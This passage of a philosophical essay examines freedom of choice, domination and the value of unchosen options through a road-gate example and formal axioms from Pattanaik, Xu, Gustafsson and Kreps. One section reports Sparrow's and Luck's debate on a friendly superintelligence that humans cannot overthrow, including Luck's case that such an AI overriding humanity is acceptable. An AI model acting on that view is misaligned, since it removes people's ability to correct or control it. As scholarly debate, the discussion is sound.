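The official knows about her gates, and Pettit considers such knowledge essential to domination. In his view, a person who doesn't know that they could interfere does not yet have the power to do so, and therefore dominates nobody. He also treats interference as something people do knowingly. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) illustrates this with a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes the favourite seat of a woman who boards a few stops later. The passenger spoils her plan but does not make her unfree in the republican sense.

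Other theorists also have to account for the seat. Dowding and van Hees conclude that theories of negative freedom might avoid some counterintuitive results by including more in the description of a constraint. The obvious addition is intention, so that an obstacle reduces freedom only if somebody meant it as one. The woman on the Metro would then be as free as before, as would everyone else blocked by accident.

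This proposal has difficulty with indifferent dictators. Suppose a dictator builds a wall to shelter his garden from the wind, and the wall cuts a village off from its market. He has never thought about the villagers. If only intended obstacles reduce freedom, the villagers have lost none, although they would have lost some if he had built the same wall to trap them. Hindriks prefers a test of moral responsibility, under which they have lost freedom either way, because the dictator should have thought about the village. The passenger could not have known about the favourite seat and is not responsible for the woman's disappointment.

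The intention test is most lenient towards an agent that pursues one good aim and overlooks everything else, as a benevolent optimiser might. Hindriks's test is stricter, but it applies only if someone is responsible for removing the options.

When a machine is in control, it can be hard to say who is dominating people. Hamilton discusses a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because it would leave less to the moods and discretion of officials. But they add that a bank's loan algorithm might pass on the will of its creators, so customers need a way to challenge its decisions. Similarly, if a simple program runs the gates, whoever can rewrite the program may be dominating the driver.

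Hamilton thinks existing algorithms already threaten republican freedom. In one of his examples, a man who wants to surprise his partner with an engagement ring shops in a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't appear on other devices. He has changed his behaviour to suit a system he can't control, even though nobody has stopped him doing anything. His case is more like Ernest's flattery than the case of the driver who has never heard of the controller, because the man knows what the system may do.

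### Getting what one would have chosen

A kind controller can also do what people would choose, rather than just leave them alone. For example, a driverless car without any controls might take its passenger to work by road A because the passenger would have chosen it. If the passenger came to prefer road B, the car would take B. The economist Amartya Sen calls this *indirect liberty*. Somebody else controls the outcome, but it is the one the person would have chosen themselves.

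The idea is appealing because nobody can personally control everything that affects their life. Suppose a doctor gives an unconscious patient the treatment he would have chosen, although she would have chosen a different one. She respects his choices in a way she would not have if she had followed her own preference, even though he had no control over what happened.

Indirect liberty depends on what would happen if the person wanted something else. A car that can only drive along A also gives the passenger what they want, but by luck. So closing B and C reduces indirect liberty unless the controller would reopen them for a passenger who came to want them. If it would, the passenger has full indirect liberty and lacks only control.

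Republicans think your freedom depends on whether you control the person interfering with you. As Moen explains Pettit's view, it isn't enough that this person happens to want to do what you would have told them to do. You must be able to make them do it. In Pettit's example, a drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. That evening the drinker asks for the key and the friend refuses. On the pure negative view, the drinker is unfree to open the cupboard. Pettit denies that the friend has made him unfree, because the friend is following instructions that the drinker gave and can still enforce. The doctor, by contrast, follows the patient's wishes only because she has decided to.

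### The friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, intelligent machines might keep us as pets. More recently, people worried about superintelligent AI have hoped to make it friendly, meaning generally well disposed to human beings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) reconstructs his argument as follows: we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us; a friendly superintelligence would dominate us; therefore we should not want one to exist.

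Sparrow considers several ways in which friendliness might prevent domination. The AI might interfere only when that is in our interests, but Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. It might ask us what we want and listen to the answer. A good government does that too, but its citizens can overthrow it if it stops, and Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence. Finally, its designers might make it incapable of wanting to harm us. Sparrow doubts that they could, and also wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent at all. Luck replies to this last doubt that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

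Luck's main reply is that the argument applies equally to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, traits from which perfect goodness is supposed to follow. People could not control how such a being interfered with them, remove it from power, or look it in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist, however good God would be. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does.

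Some people would be content to hope that there is no God, so the comparison between God and a friendly AI gives them no reason to reject Sparrow's argument. The comparison also doesn't show that a friendly AI would leave us free. Luck grants that we would lose freedom under either, but rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free.

To support this, Luck describes two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity develop technology that makes people decadent and fearful, until they decide to attack alien civilisations before these can become a threat. In one, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates humanity.

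Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while the controller can still interfere when that is right. The controller may interfere to prevent harms other than the loss of freedom, but preventing a harm doesn't always justify interfering, because the freedom lost counts against it. Luck would not have the controller stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but he would have it stop one who burns the child with a cigarette.

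The two futures make a good case for letting somebody stop people from destroying others. Republicans already accept that governments may do this, provided that citizens control the government. Luck adds that a power nobody controls may also be acceptable, and his best support for this comes from parenthood. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that eliminating parents' power over their children would deprive the children of things that matter more, including adequate care and intimacy. But Luck notes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and most children eventually grow out of their parents' power. He is also not very confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of master. Luck and Sparrow therefore disagree mostly about how much freedom is worth, and little about whether we would lose it.

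### The closed road and the power to close it

In each situation below, a friendly superintelligence controls the gates, and the driver wants A, takes A and gets 10. The table shows whether the driver is less than fully free under each account.

| Situation | Non-frustration | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller has closed B and C. | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| All roads are open, but the controller would close B or C if the driver turned towards it. | No loss | Loss | Loss |
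| All roads are open, and the controller could close any of them but never would. | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| All roads are open, and nobody can close them at will. | No loss | No loss | No loss |

Sparrow's complaint applies to the third situation as much as to the first, so it can't explain what more the driver loses when the controller actually closes B and C. The two complaints also need different remedies. Reopening the roads would undo the closure but leave the controller as powerful as before. If the controller lost its power after demolishing B and C, the driver would no longer have a master but would still have only one road.

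A road can also be closed without dominating anyone. Suppose the town's drivers vote to close B and C and spend the money on A, and can reverse the decision whenever they like. They are like the drinker who gave away his key. Carter and Kramer would still say that nobody is free to drive along B, but the drivers are not at anyone's mercy.

Luck's defence of a friendly master gives more support to having the power to close roads than to closing them. His ideal controller leaves people as much freedom as it can and interferes only for a good enough reason. Closing roads that nobody uses does not prevent an atrocity, or even a minor harm such as a harsh scolding. If the closures make the drive along A slightly smoother, the controller would have to weigh that benefit against the lost freedom, and it would presumably leave B and C open in most versions of the case.

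It also matters which roads the controller can close. If it can close A, the driver gets 10 only because the controller allows it, and even Hobbes would see a loss if the controller then closed the road. Suppose instead that it can close only B and C. A driver who is certain never to want those roads has no reason to fear the controller or defer to it, and so passes the eyeball test. If passing is enough for freedom, people can become free by losing interest in B, which is the result Berlin found absurd. If it isn't enough, the objection to the controller's power must rest on something other than fear and deference, and the only candidate left is that B and C are worth having open. So power over options the driver would never choose threatens the driver's freedom only if losing those options would be a loss.

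## Theorems on what an unchosen option is worth

Since the late 1970s, economists and some philosophers have proposed general principles, called axioms, for ranking sets of options, and have proved which rankings satisfy all of them. This method is more general than thought experiments about closed doors, which involve judging one case at a time. A proof can show what else a person must accept if they think the driver's unused roads have value, but it cannot establish that the roads do have value.

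Let S and T be option sets. S ≽ T means that S is at least as good as T, S ≻ T that S is better, and S ~ T that they are equally good. "Better" can mean that a set offers more freedom or that its freedom is worth more, and some of the disputes below arise because people mean different things by it.

### The indirect utility rule

Economists usually start from the *indirect utility rule*, by which an option set is worth exactly as much as its best member. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, define it as follows, where max(S) is the option in S that the person ranks highest:

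S ≽ T if and only if max(S) is at least as good as max(T)

Under this rule, shrinking a set S to a smaller set S′ does not reduce its value if S′ still contains max(S). Everything in S′ was already in S, so max(S) is also the best member of S′, and S′ ~ S. For the driver, {A, B, C} and {A} are both worth 10. Closing a thousand other roads worth 9.9 each would also leave the value at 10.

The economist David Kreps assumed that if S ≽ T, then adding all of T to S makes no difference, so S ~ S ∪ T. Any complete and transitive ranking of sets with this property is the indirect utility rule for some ranking of the options. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), Foster derives the rule from other axioms. Under one of these, which he calls composition, if S is at least as good as T and at least as good as V, it is at least as good as T and V combined. A driver who would rather have A than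 B, and rather have A than C, must then prefer A alone to a choice between B and C.

That is reasonable if only the journey matters. But B and C together offer a choice that neither offers alone, so anyone who values choosing will reject composition. The zero loss therefore restates that assumption, and can't be used as evidence against people who think unchosen options matter. Barberà and colleagues call the position behind the rule welfarist, though they add that a welfarist can depart from it if "utility" in the model leaves out part of well-being.

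### Counting

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu went to the other extreme and ignored how good the options are. They proposed three axioms for ranking finite sets by freedom of choice:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Somebody with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
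- *Strong independence*: if x is in neither S nor T, then S ≽ T if and only if S ∪ {x} ≽ T ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away again, does not change their order.

Only one transitive ranking satisfies all three, and it simply counts the options. The three roads are enough to show how the proof works:

1. By indifference between no-choice situations, {A} ~ {B}.
2. Add C to both. By strong independence, {A, C} ~ {B, C}. The same reasoning makes every pair of roads equal to every other pair.
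3. By simple expansion monotonicity, {A, B} ≻ {A}.
4. Add C to both. By strong independence, {A, B, C} ≻ {A, C}.
5. By simple expansion monotonicity again, {A, C} ≻ {A}. So, by transitivity, {A, B, C} ≻ {A}.

Repeating these steps gives the result for finite sets of any size. Sets of equal size tie. A larger set ranks above a smaller one because it contains a subset that ties with the smaller set, and adding each remaining option to that subset improves it.

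Closing B and C therefore reduces the driver's freedom, because the theorem ranks three options above one. The theorem gives only an order, so it doesn't show that the driver's freedom has fallen by two-thirds. The philosopher Hillel Steiner had earlier proposed a numerical measure, which divides the number of actions a person is free to take by the total number of actions listed, both free and unfree. For the driver, this falls from 3/3 to 1/3.

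Counting also implies that {B, C} ≻ {A}, so the driver would keep more freedom if somebody closed A, the road they want, than if somebody closed B and C, the roads they don't want. This is tolerable if the ranking measures only how much freedom there is. Ferreira reports in *Freedom counts* that most survey participants also go by size when they rank sets by freedom. The ranking is much less plausible as a ranking of what is worth having, because the driver gets 7 from {B, C} and 10 from {A}.

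Foster weakened the axioms one by one to find which ones force this result. If he requires only that an extra option not reduce freedom, two rankings are possible: counting, and a trivial ranking on which all sets are equal. If he also requires the order between sets to hold only when options are added, and not necessarily when they are removed, the possible rankings count options up to some ceiling, beyond which more options add nothing. With a ceiling of two, the driver loses no freedom when B closes but loses some when C closes as well. None of these rankings depends on what the options are like. Foster traces this to indifference between no-choice situations, which makes every single option count the same and so leaves only the number of options to compare.

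Even the number of options depends on how one describes them. If the two lanes of road A count as separate options, the driver still has a choice after roads B and C close. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposes comparing the range the options cover instead of their number. Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought simple counting was too naive.

### Combining number and quality

Sen objected to the first axiom with an example about going home from the office. In one situation he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. He would choose to walk, so he found it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he can only hop as when he can only walk. His objection also applies to the second axiom, since permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

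He also gives the more violent example of being beheaded at dawn. Pattanaik and Xu later agreed that adding this option would not normally increase an agent's freedom, as Potoms and Lauwers (2012) report in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*.

Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed two *lexicographic* rules to account for both the quality and the number of options. Each rule applies one criterion first and uses the other only to break ties. The utility-first rule compares the best option in each set and counts the options only if the best ones are equally good. The counting-first rule applies the same criteria in reverse order.

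Both rules rank {A, B, C} above {A}, but they rank {A} and {B, C} differently. The utility-first rule puts {A} higher because A is the best road, and the counting-first rule puts {B, C} higher because it has two roads.

Under the utility-first rule, the unchosen roads matter only when everything else is equal. If closing them pays for resurfacing A, which raises A's value from 10 to 10.01, the closure is an improvement, even if it removes a thousand roads. Under the counting-first rule, no improvement to A could justify closing even one road. Hardly anyone who cares about both the quality of the best road and the number of roads would accept either rule.

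Foster mentions a compromise that averages the number of options in a set and the number of options, inside or outside the set, that its best member equals or beats. With all three roads open, the score is (3 + 3)/2 = 3. With only A open, it is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and with only B and C open, it is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. Closing the two unwanted roads therefore lowers the score as much as closing the wanted one. Other weights would give other results, and the axioms don't determine which weights to use.

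Potoms and Lauwers suggest another rule, which compares the best options and, if they tie, counts only those as good as the best. This count excludes the beheading, but it also excludes B and C, because the driver ranks both below A.

The table compares these rules and includes road D, which is road A with a ten-minute stop at a pointless barrier.

| Rule | {A, B, C} or {A}? | {B, C} or {A}? | {A, D} or {A}? |
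|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect utility | Equal | {A} | Equal |
| Counting | {A, B, C} | {B, C} | {A, D} |
| Utility first, then counting | {A, B, C} | {A} | {A, D} |
| Counting first, then utility | {A, B, C} | {B, C} | {A, D} |
| Utility first, then counting only the equal best | Equal | {A} | Equal |

Someone who thinks that losing B and C matters but losing D does not would want "{A, B, C}" in the first column of answers and "Equal" in the last. None of the rules gives this combination. They use only the number of options and the driver's own ranking, in which B, C and D all simply rank below A. To distinguish B from D, a rule must also take into account what other reasonable people might want.

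### What a reasonable person could prefer

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already used this information in 1982. They call an option in a set significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. The coastal road B is significant in {A, B}, but D is not significant in {A, D}. They propose that adding a significant option makes a set better, adding an insignificant one leaves it equally good, and all sets with one option are equally good.

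Each proposal is plausible, but together they are inconsistent. Jones and Sugden imagine a prisoner who is locked in his cell every night. One night the prison stops locking the cells, but guards outside will shoot anyone who leaves. Every reasonable person would prefer staying to being shot, so:

1. Adding "stay" to {shot} adds a significant option, so {stay, shot} ≻ {shot}.
2. All sets with one option are equal, so {shot} ~ {stay}.
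3. Adding "shot" to {stay} adds an insignificant option, so {stay} ~ {stay, shot}.
4. So {stay, shot} ≻ {stay, shot}, and the set is better than itself.

Jones and Sugden think the contradiction arises because people value freedom of choice for two reasons. One is that a set of options can satisfy many reasonable preferences. The other is that it requires people to make significant choices, which John Stuart Mill thought developed their faculties. Adding "stay" to {shot} satisfies preferences better, but choosing between the two takes no thought. People accept all three principles because they switch between the two reasons without noticing.

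If this diagnosis is right, freedom still has value, but we have to say which kind. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson draws a more drastic conclusion from a similar theorem.

### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, asks whether freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. If it is, he argues, it should be better overall to choose between buying insurance and skipping it than to be forced to buy it, even for someone who would buy it anyway. Taking away this person's power to skip is an optimum-preserving restriction, like closing B and C. (Sen's case of a person who fasts although they could eat has the same structure.)

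Gustafsson distinguishes preferences that rationality requires from those that it merely permits. For example, insurance reduces future risk but costs money now, so a rational person may prefer either to buy it or to skip it. But if the same insurance is also available free, a rational person must prefer the free insurance to both of those options. He defends five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable.

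| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Value of Rational Diversity | If a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}. |
| Insignificance of Dominated Options | Adding options does not improve freedom of choice if the set already contains an option that every rational person must prefer to each of them. |
| Harmlessness of Expansions | Adding options never makes freedom of choice worse. |
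| Parity of No-Choice Situations | No set with one option offers better freedom of choice than another set with one option. |
| Transitivity | If S is at least as good as T, and T is at least as good as V, then S is at least as good as V. |

A further condition, the Existence of Dominated Diversity, says that there are options related like the three in the insurance example. Gustafsson also cites Sugden's example of a dental operation that comes in three versions, one painful, one with side effects and one with neither. With *better* meaning "offers intrinsically better freedom of choice", the derivation goes as follows:

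1. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free}, by Harmlessness.
2. {buy, skip, free} is not better than {free}, by Insignificance, because free insurance dominates the other two options.
3. So {free} and {buy, skip, free} are equally good.
4. {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip}, by Harmlessness.
5. {buy, skip} is better than {buy}, by Rational Diversity.
6. So {free} is better than {buy}, by Transitivity.
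7. But {free} is not better than {buy}, by Parity.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one condition is false. Gustafsson rejects Rational Diversity because it is the only condition that implies that some sets offer more valuable freedom of choice than others. The remaining conditions can all be true if all sets are equally lacking in such value. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

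Gustafsson's theorem is harder to reject than the one about the prisoner. He thinks a defender of freedom can deny that adding "stay" to {shot} improves freedom of choice, since the prisoner may only have gained a better outcome. Rational Diversity applies only where rational people could prefer either option, which is where choosing seems most worthwhile. It therefore excludes the prisoner's case, because no rational person would prefer being shot.

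Suppose rational drivers could differ over which of roads A, B and C to take, and a controller builds a new road E that every rational driver must prefer to all three. By Harmlessness, building E does not reduce freedom of choice. The controller then closes A, B and C, and by Insignificance this does not reduce it either. E alone is therefore at least as good for freedom of choice as the three original roads. By Rational Diversity and Harmlessness, those three roads were better than A alone, so E alone must also be better than A alone, which contradicts Parity.

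As the driver's options went from the three original roads to E alone, either the driver lost something at some step or there was nothing to lose. The replies to Gustafsson disagree mainly about which of these is true.

### Did the new option take something away?

One reply is to reject Harmlessness. Before the controller built E, drivers had to weigh the coast against the shorter journey, but now E is obviously the best choice. If freedom of choice is valuable because there are several options one could rationally take, E has reduced that value by leaving drivers only one such option. Sugden similarly says that a larger set can offer less scope for significant choosing if the extra option makes the decision trivial.

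Gustafsson objects that this view gives the wrong result when the new option is only slightly better. Suppose half the drivers value A at 10 and B at 2, and the other half value B at 10 and A at 2. Everyone values E at 10.01. Building E makes each driver 0.01 better off, but on this view it also destroys a choice they disagreed about strongly. If that choice was worth more than 0.01, adding another good road leaves the drivers worse off overall. Gustafsson thinks this is a strange thing for a liberal to believe, and most people will probably agree.

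However, Gustafsson makes a concession elsewhere that counts against another of his conditions. The philosopher Giuliano Pontara had compared a set offering a valuable choice with a single option that everyone would like very slightly more than anything in the set. Gustafsson thinks someone who believes freedom has intrinsic value could reasonably prefer the set. Such a person would rather have roads A, B and C than E alone. If they also agree that adding E to the other roads makes nothing worse, they must prefer all four roads to E alone. But they would take E in both cases, and E dominates the other three. So anyone who shares both judgements has a reason to think that losing dominated options can matter.

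### Saying no

The philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects the Insignificance of Dominated Options. He thinks agency is an ideal that consists in affecting the world and determining facts about it, and that people realise it more fully when they have more options. Somebody with only the best of ten options can accept it, while somebody with all ten is also able, in Hurka's words, "to say no nine times", and is responsible for those refusals.

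By this argument, closing B and C makes the driver less of an agent. With all three roads open, the driver determined whether the car went along the coast, but with B closed, the car would have stayed away from the coast whatever the driver decided. Frankfurt's example suggests that the driver may still be responsible for deciding against B, but that doesn't refute Hurka, who also cares about which facts a decision settles.

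Gustafsson answers with the example of an employee whose employer lets her lower her salary to any amount she likes, without pressuring her to do so. Other things being equal, a rational person must prefer more money. The employee can now reject a huge number of lower salaries, so on Hurka's view her situation has improved in one intrinsically valuable respect. Gustafsson finds it implausible that these options are valuable in any way.

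A large pay cut would change her life, so it would count even if Hurka excluded trivial options. He might exclude them, since he considered the objection that agency over unimportant matters has little value. If neighbouring salaries are too alike, Gustafsson can instead offer her just a few cuts of very different sizes. The offer also does her no hidden harm, because Gustafsson supposes that she ignores it and goes on earning the same.

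The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because it makes us suspicious of the employer. A real employee would wonder what the offer meant. Road D raises less suspicion, and it still seems odd to say that drivers gain something by being able to refuse a pointless wait.

Gustafsson adds a general argument. If someone has free insurance, adding two more free policies that differ from it only in ways no rational person could care about does not improve their freedom of choice in a way that matters. Making the new policies worse, until one costs money and the other provides no cover, can't improve it either. The result is {free, buy, skip}, so adding two dominated options to free insurance does not improve freedom of choice in a way that matters.

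Hurka can object at the first stage, because two more policies are two more things to turn down. The argument therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks every refusal counts. But it does show that such a person must value near-copies of what people already have, which few people who believe in the value of choice want to do.

### Is one lone option as good as another?

Sen appears to reject Parity. He imagines a Sunday on which he could read any of his books and chooses *Cymbeline*. His freedom is reduced if somebody orders him to read *Cymbeline*, and also if somebody orders him to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol, but Sen thinks it absurd to call him equally unfree in both cases. In the road example, he would say that closing B and C reduces the driver's freedom, but by less than closing A and B, which forces the driver onto C.

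Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves any choice, so they can't differ in freedom of choice. He thinks Sen is using "freedom" more widely, to include the freedom to lead the life one would choose. On that reading, Sen doesn't contradict Parity at all. (Matthew Kramer raises another difficulty, that a person with one thing to do can always not do it, so the driver can at least stay at home. Gustafsson avoids this by letting an option set include outcomes that somebody forces on a person.)

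If Sen's wider freedom is also valuable, unchosen options can have value without any paradox. Jones and Sugden's diagnosis helps here by separating two views of why options matter. If options matter because they can satisfy many reasonable preferences, free insurance by itself is better than compulsory paid insurance, so Parity is false. If they matter because they require significant choices, Parity is true but Harmlessness is false, because adding free insurance to the other two options leaves nothing to think about. Each view is consistent on its own.

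Gustafsson replies that even if freedom of choice has several kinds of intrinsic value, his conditions should hold for the overall value that combines them. This is not convincing. Suppose the overall value is the sum of two kinds of value. Two single-option menus are then equal in one kind but can differ in the other, so their totals can differ. Parity would hold for the combined value only if satisfying many preferences were no part of the value of freedom of choice, and Jones and Sugden argue that it is a part.

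Their two views also lead to the same conclusion about the original roads. The coastal road, B, satisfies preferences that A does not, and choosing between them takes some thought. Road A better satisfies every reasonable preference that D satisfies, and nobody has to think about whether to take D. The views differ only on cases like road E, so a person can hold that closing B is a loss and closing D is not without deciding between them.

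### The cost of closing unchosen and dominated roads

The theorem therefore makes the difference between unchosen and dominated options much more important. If rational people could differ over the roads, Rational Diversity makes {A, B} better than {A}, and Harmlessness makes {A, B, C} at least as good as {A, B}. By Transitivity, closing B and C makes the driver's freedom of choice worse. By Insignificance, closing D does not, as long as A stays open. Keeping both results means giving up one of the other conditions, which Jones and Sugden's two views show is possible. Following Gustafsson gives only the result about D.

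The distinction also changes what information an optimiser would need. Under the indirect utility rule, a controller that has learned the driver's ranking can close every road except A without reducing the value of the driver's options. To close only dominated roads, it also needs to know what any rational person in the driver's place could prefer, which information about this driver alone can't provide. For example, a driver who likes to finish an audiobook chapter before work might welcome the ten-minute wait at the barrier on D, in which case D isn't dominated.

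On a view usually traced to David Hume, reason never requires anyone to prefer one option to another. No option would then be dominated, and closing D would be as bad as closing B. Gustafsson points out that it would then be hard to explain why adding a copy of one car with a defective gearbox does not make a choice of cars more valuable. Most people will want to count some options as dominated, although the audiobook suggests that they should be slow to do so.

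One way to try to repair the counting rule is to count only the options that matter. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential in a set if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they pool them, find the essential options in the pool, and see which set contains more of these. This rule reduces to counting if every option is essential, and to the indirect utility rule if each set has just one essential option.

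This rule can rank sets in a cycle. Suppose E dominates A, B and C as before, but some reasonable drivers would still prefer one of two mountain roads, F and G. Nobody has reason to ignore any road in the pool {A, B, C, F, G}, so {A, B, C} beats {F, G} by three to two. {F, G} beats {E} by two to one. But {E} beats {A, B, C} by one to zero, because E makes all three inessential. Puppe and Xu conclude that the rule is transitive only in very restricted circumstances and that ranking sets by freedom needs more information than the rule uses. We can say that the driver loses something when B is removed and nothing when D is removed, but we don't yet have a reliable way to measure how much.

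Even if Gustafsson is right that the loss has no intrinsic importance, spare roads are useful to drivers who might change their minds, unlike the one in the example. Ian Carter compares freedom to money, which people value both for particular purchases and because it will help them get whatever they turn out to want.

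## Models of uncertain preferences, in which lost options cost welfare

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives the standard model of why spare options are useful to a person who might change their mind. In this model, the person first chooses a set of options and later picks one from that set.

Kreps assumes that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, so extra options never do harm. He drops the assumption behind the indirect utility rule, by which a set is worth exactly as much as its best member, and allows two sets together to be strictly better than either alone. He also requires that if adding some options to a set makes it no better, adding them after the set has grown makes it no better either. Anyone who ranks finite sets in this way acts as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a set S by this sum:

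V(S) = Σ p(t) × max u(x, t)

Here t is a taste the person might have, p(t) is its probability, and u(x, t) is what option x is worth to a person with that taste. For each taste, "max" gives the value of the best option x in S, and Σ adds up the results over all tastes.

Suppose the driver will probably have the usual taste but may go off road A.

| Taste | Probability | A | B | C | Best of all three | A alone |
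|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed | 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

With all three roads open, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. With only A open, it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Closing B and C therefore lowers the expected value by 1.0. If the numbers measure well-being, a pure welfarist can object to the closure without mentioning freedom.

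The whole loss comes from the chance that the driver will want to take another road. While B is open, C is never the best road under either taste, so closing C doesn't reduce welfare. If B has already closed, C is the fallback for a driver who no longer prefers A, and closing it reduces welfare by 0.4. The model therefore gives a reason to keep options that the driver might have taken but didn't. It gives no reason to keep options that the driver is certain never to take, so a driver who was always going to take A loses nothing when the other roads close.

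Kreps's model does not fully determine the tastes. Halving the chance of the changed taste and doubling the stakes under it leaves its contribution to the sum the same, so the 0.2 chance cannot be inferred from the driver's choices among sets of roads. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enrich the sets that people choose among and show that the collection of possible tastes is then essentially unique. They mention that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, a driver can sensibly want spare roads without being able to list what might go wrong with A.

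A preference for more options is therefore ambiguous evidence that someone values freedom of choice. As Barberà and colleagues point out, somebody who ranks {A, B} above {A}, and {A} above {B}, may value that freedom, or may only want flexibility in case their taste changes or A becomes unavailable. To find out which, we have to remove the uncertainty and see whether the preference remains.

### A controller that learns the taste first

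Suppose the controller learns each morning which taste the driver has that day and leaves open only the best road for that taste, which is A on usual days and B on the others. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, the same as with all three roads open. The loss of 1.0 disappears even though the driver has only one road to take each day.

Economists have models with this structure. Nehring (1999) studies plans that assign a set of options to each state of the world. In *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), the probability of each taste also depends on the state. In the road example, the state would be whatever the controller has observed, and the assigned set would be the roads it leaves open. The driver's loss depends on how much uncertainty about taste remains after the observation. If none remains, the driver loses nothing as long as the controller leaves open the road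 the driver will prefer.

Prediction doesn't have to be perfect to weaken the case for spare roads. Say the controller identifies the taste correctly with probability q, whichever taste it is, and opens only the road that fits its guess. Opening B by mistake on a usual day costs the driver 3, and opening A by mistake on another day costs 5. Compared with leaving everything open, the expected cost is

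(1 − q) × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5) = 3.4 × (1 − q)

At 90 per cent accuracy, this loss is 0.34, and at 99 per cent it is 0.034. (Below about 71 per cent, the controller would do better to ignore its guess and always open A.) Greater accuracy shrinks the loss towards zero but never turns it into a gain, so in Kreps's model prediction alone is never a reason to close roads. But when the loss is small, a small benefit from closing them can outweigh it. If sending everyone down one road made the drive 0.1 better, a controller with more than about 97 per cent accuracy would raise the driver's expected welfare by closing the other two.

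All this assumes that the controller closes roads with gates it can reopen. If it has demolished B and C and the driver's taste changes from day to day, it can't provide B on the days the driver wants it, however well it predicts them. The driver loses 1.0 a day on average, as before. Prediction makes demolition harmless only if the driver's taste settles for good. With gates, the controller needs all the roads in working order and decides each morning which one to open, so it now has the flexibility the driver used to have. Pettit would object to that arrangement even though the driver still gets 9.4.

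### Rankings by the preferences a person might have

Kreps modelled how people choose between sets of options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a similar sum as a measure of freedom itself, because he thought freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences" (quoted in Foster). By Arrow's measure, the driver has 9.4 units of freedom with three roads and 8.4 with only road A. Some AI researchers likewise measure a person's options by averaging over goals the person might have.

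Foster's own ranking, which he calls *effective freedom*, uses no probabilities. A set S has at least as much effective freedom as T if, under every preference the person might have, the best option in S is at least as good as the best in T. S has more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one of those preferences. The three roads therefore offer more effective freedom than A alone, because B is better than A under the changed taste, but no more than A and B together, because C is never best.

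This ranking can't compare A alone with B alone, since each is better under one of the tastes. Arrow's measure can, but the result depends on the probabilities: A ranks higher if the changed taste has a probability below 3/8. Foster shows that a comparison by Arrow's measure holds under every assignment of probabilities exactly when the effective freedom ranking also makes it. So people who disagree about how likely the driver is to stop preferring road A can still agree that closing B and C is a loss to the driver.

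Foster also completes his ranking by counting the options that a set covers. A set covers an option if it contains something at least as good, whatever the person's preference. Road A covers only itself, because a driver with the changed taste likes it least. Road B covers itself and C. The count ignores how likely each taste is, so B alone gives more freedom than A alone, by two to one, even though the driver will probably want A.

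Options can also be worth much more together than apart. Foster imagines Kamala, who is sometimes in the mood for films with dancing and sometimes for films with fights. One film is worth 5 to her in the first mood and −5 in the second. Another is worth −3 in the first and 3 in the second. If the moods are equally likely, each film on its own has an expected value of 0, but the pair gives her 5 in one mood and 3 in the other, an average of 4. A third film, worth 0 in either mood, ties with each of the others. Under the composition axiom, this third film must be at least as good as the pair, because it is at least as good as each member.

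The example also shows why it matters when Kamala finds out her mood. If she knows it before she picks a film, the third film adds nothing to the other two. If she has to pick before she knows it and wants to avoid the worst outcome, she will take the third film, because it can't give her less than 0. But then the film is valuable because she chooses it. Unchosen options have value in these models only if people settle on a set before they know their preference and pick from the set afterwards.

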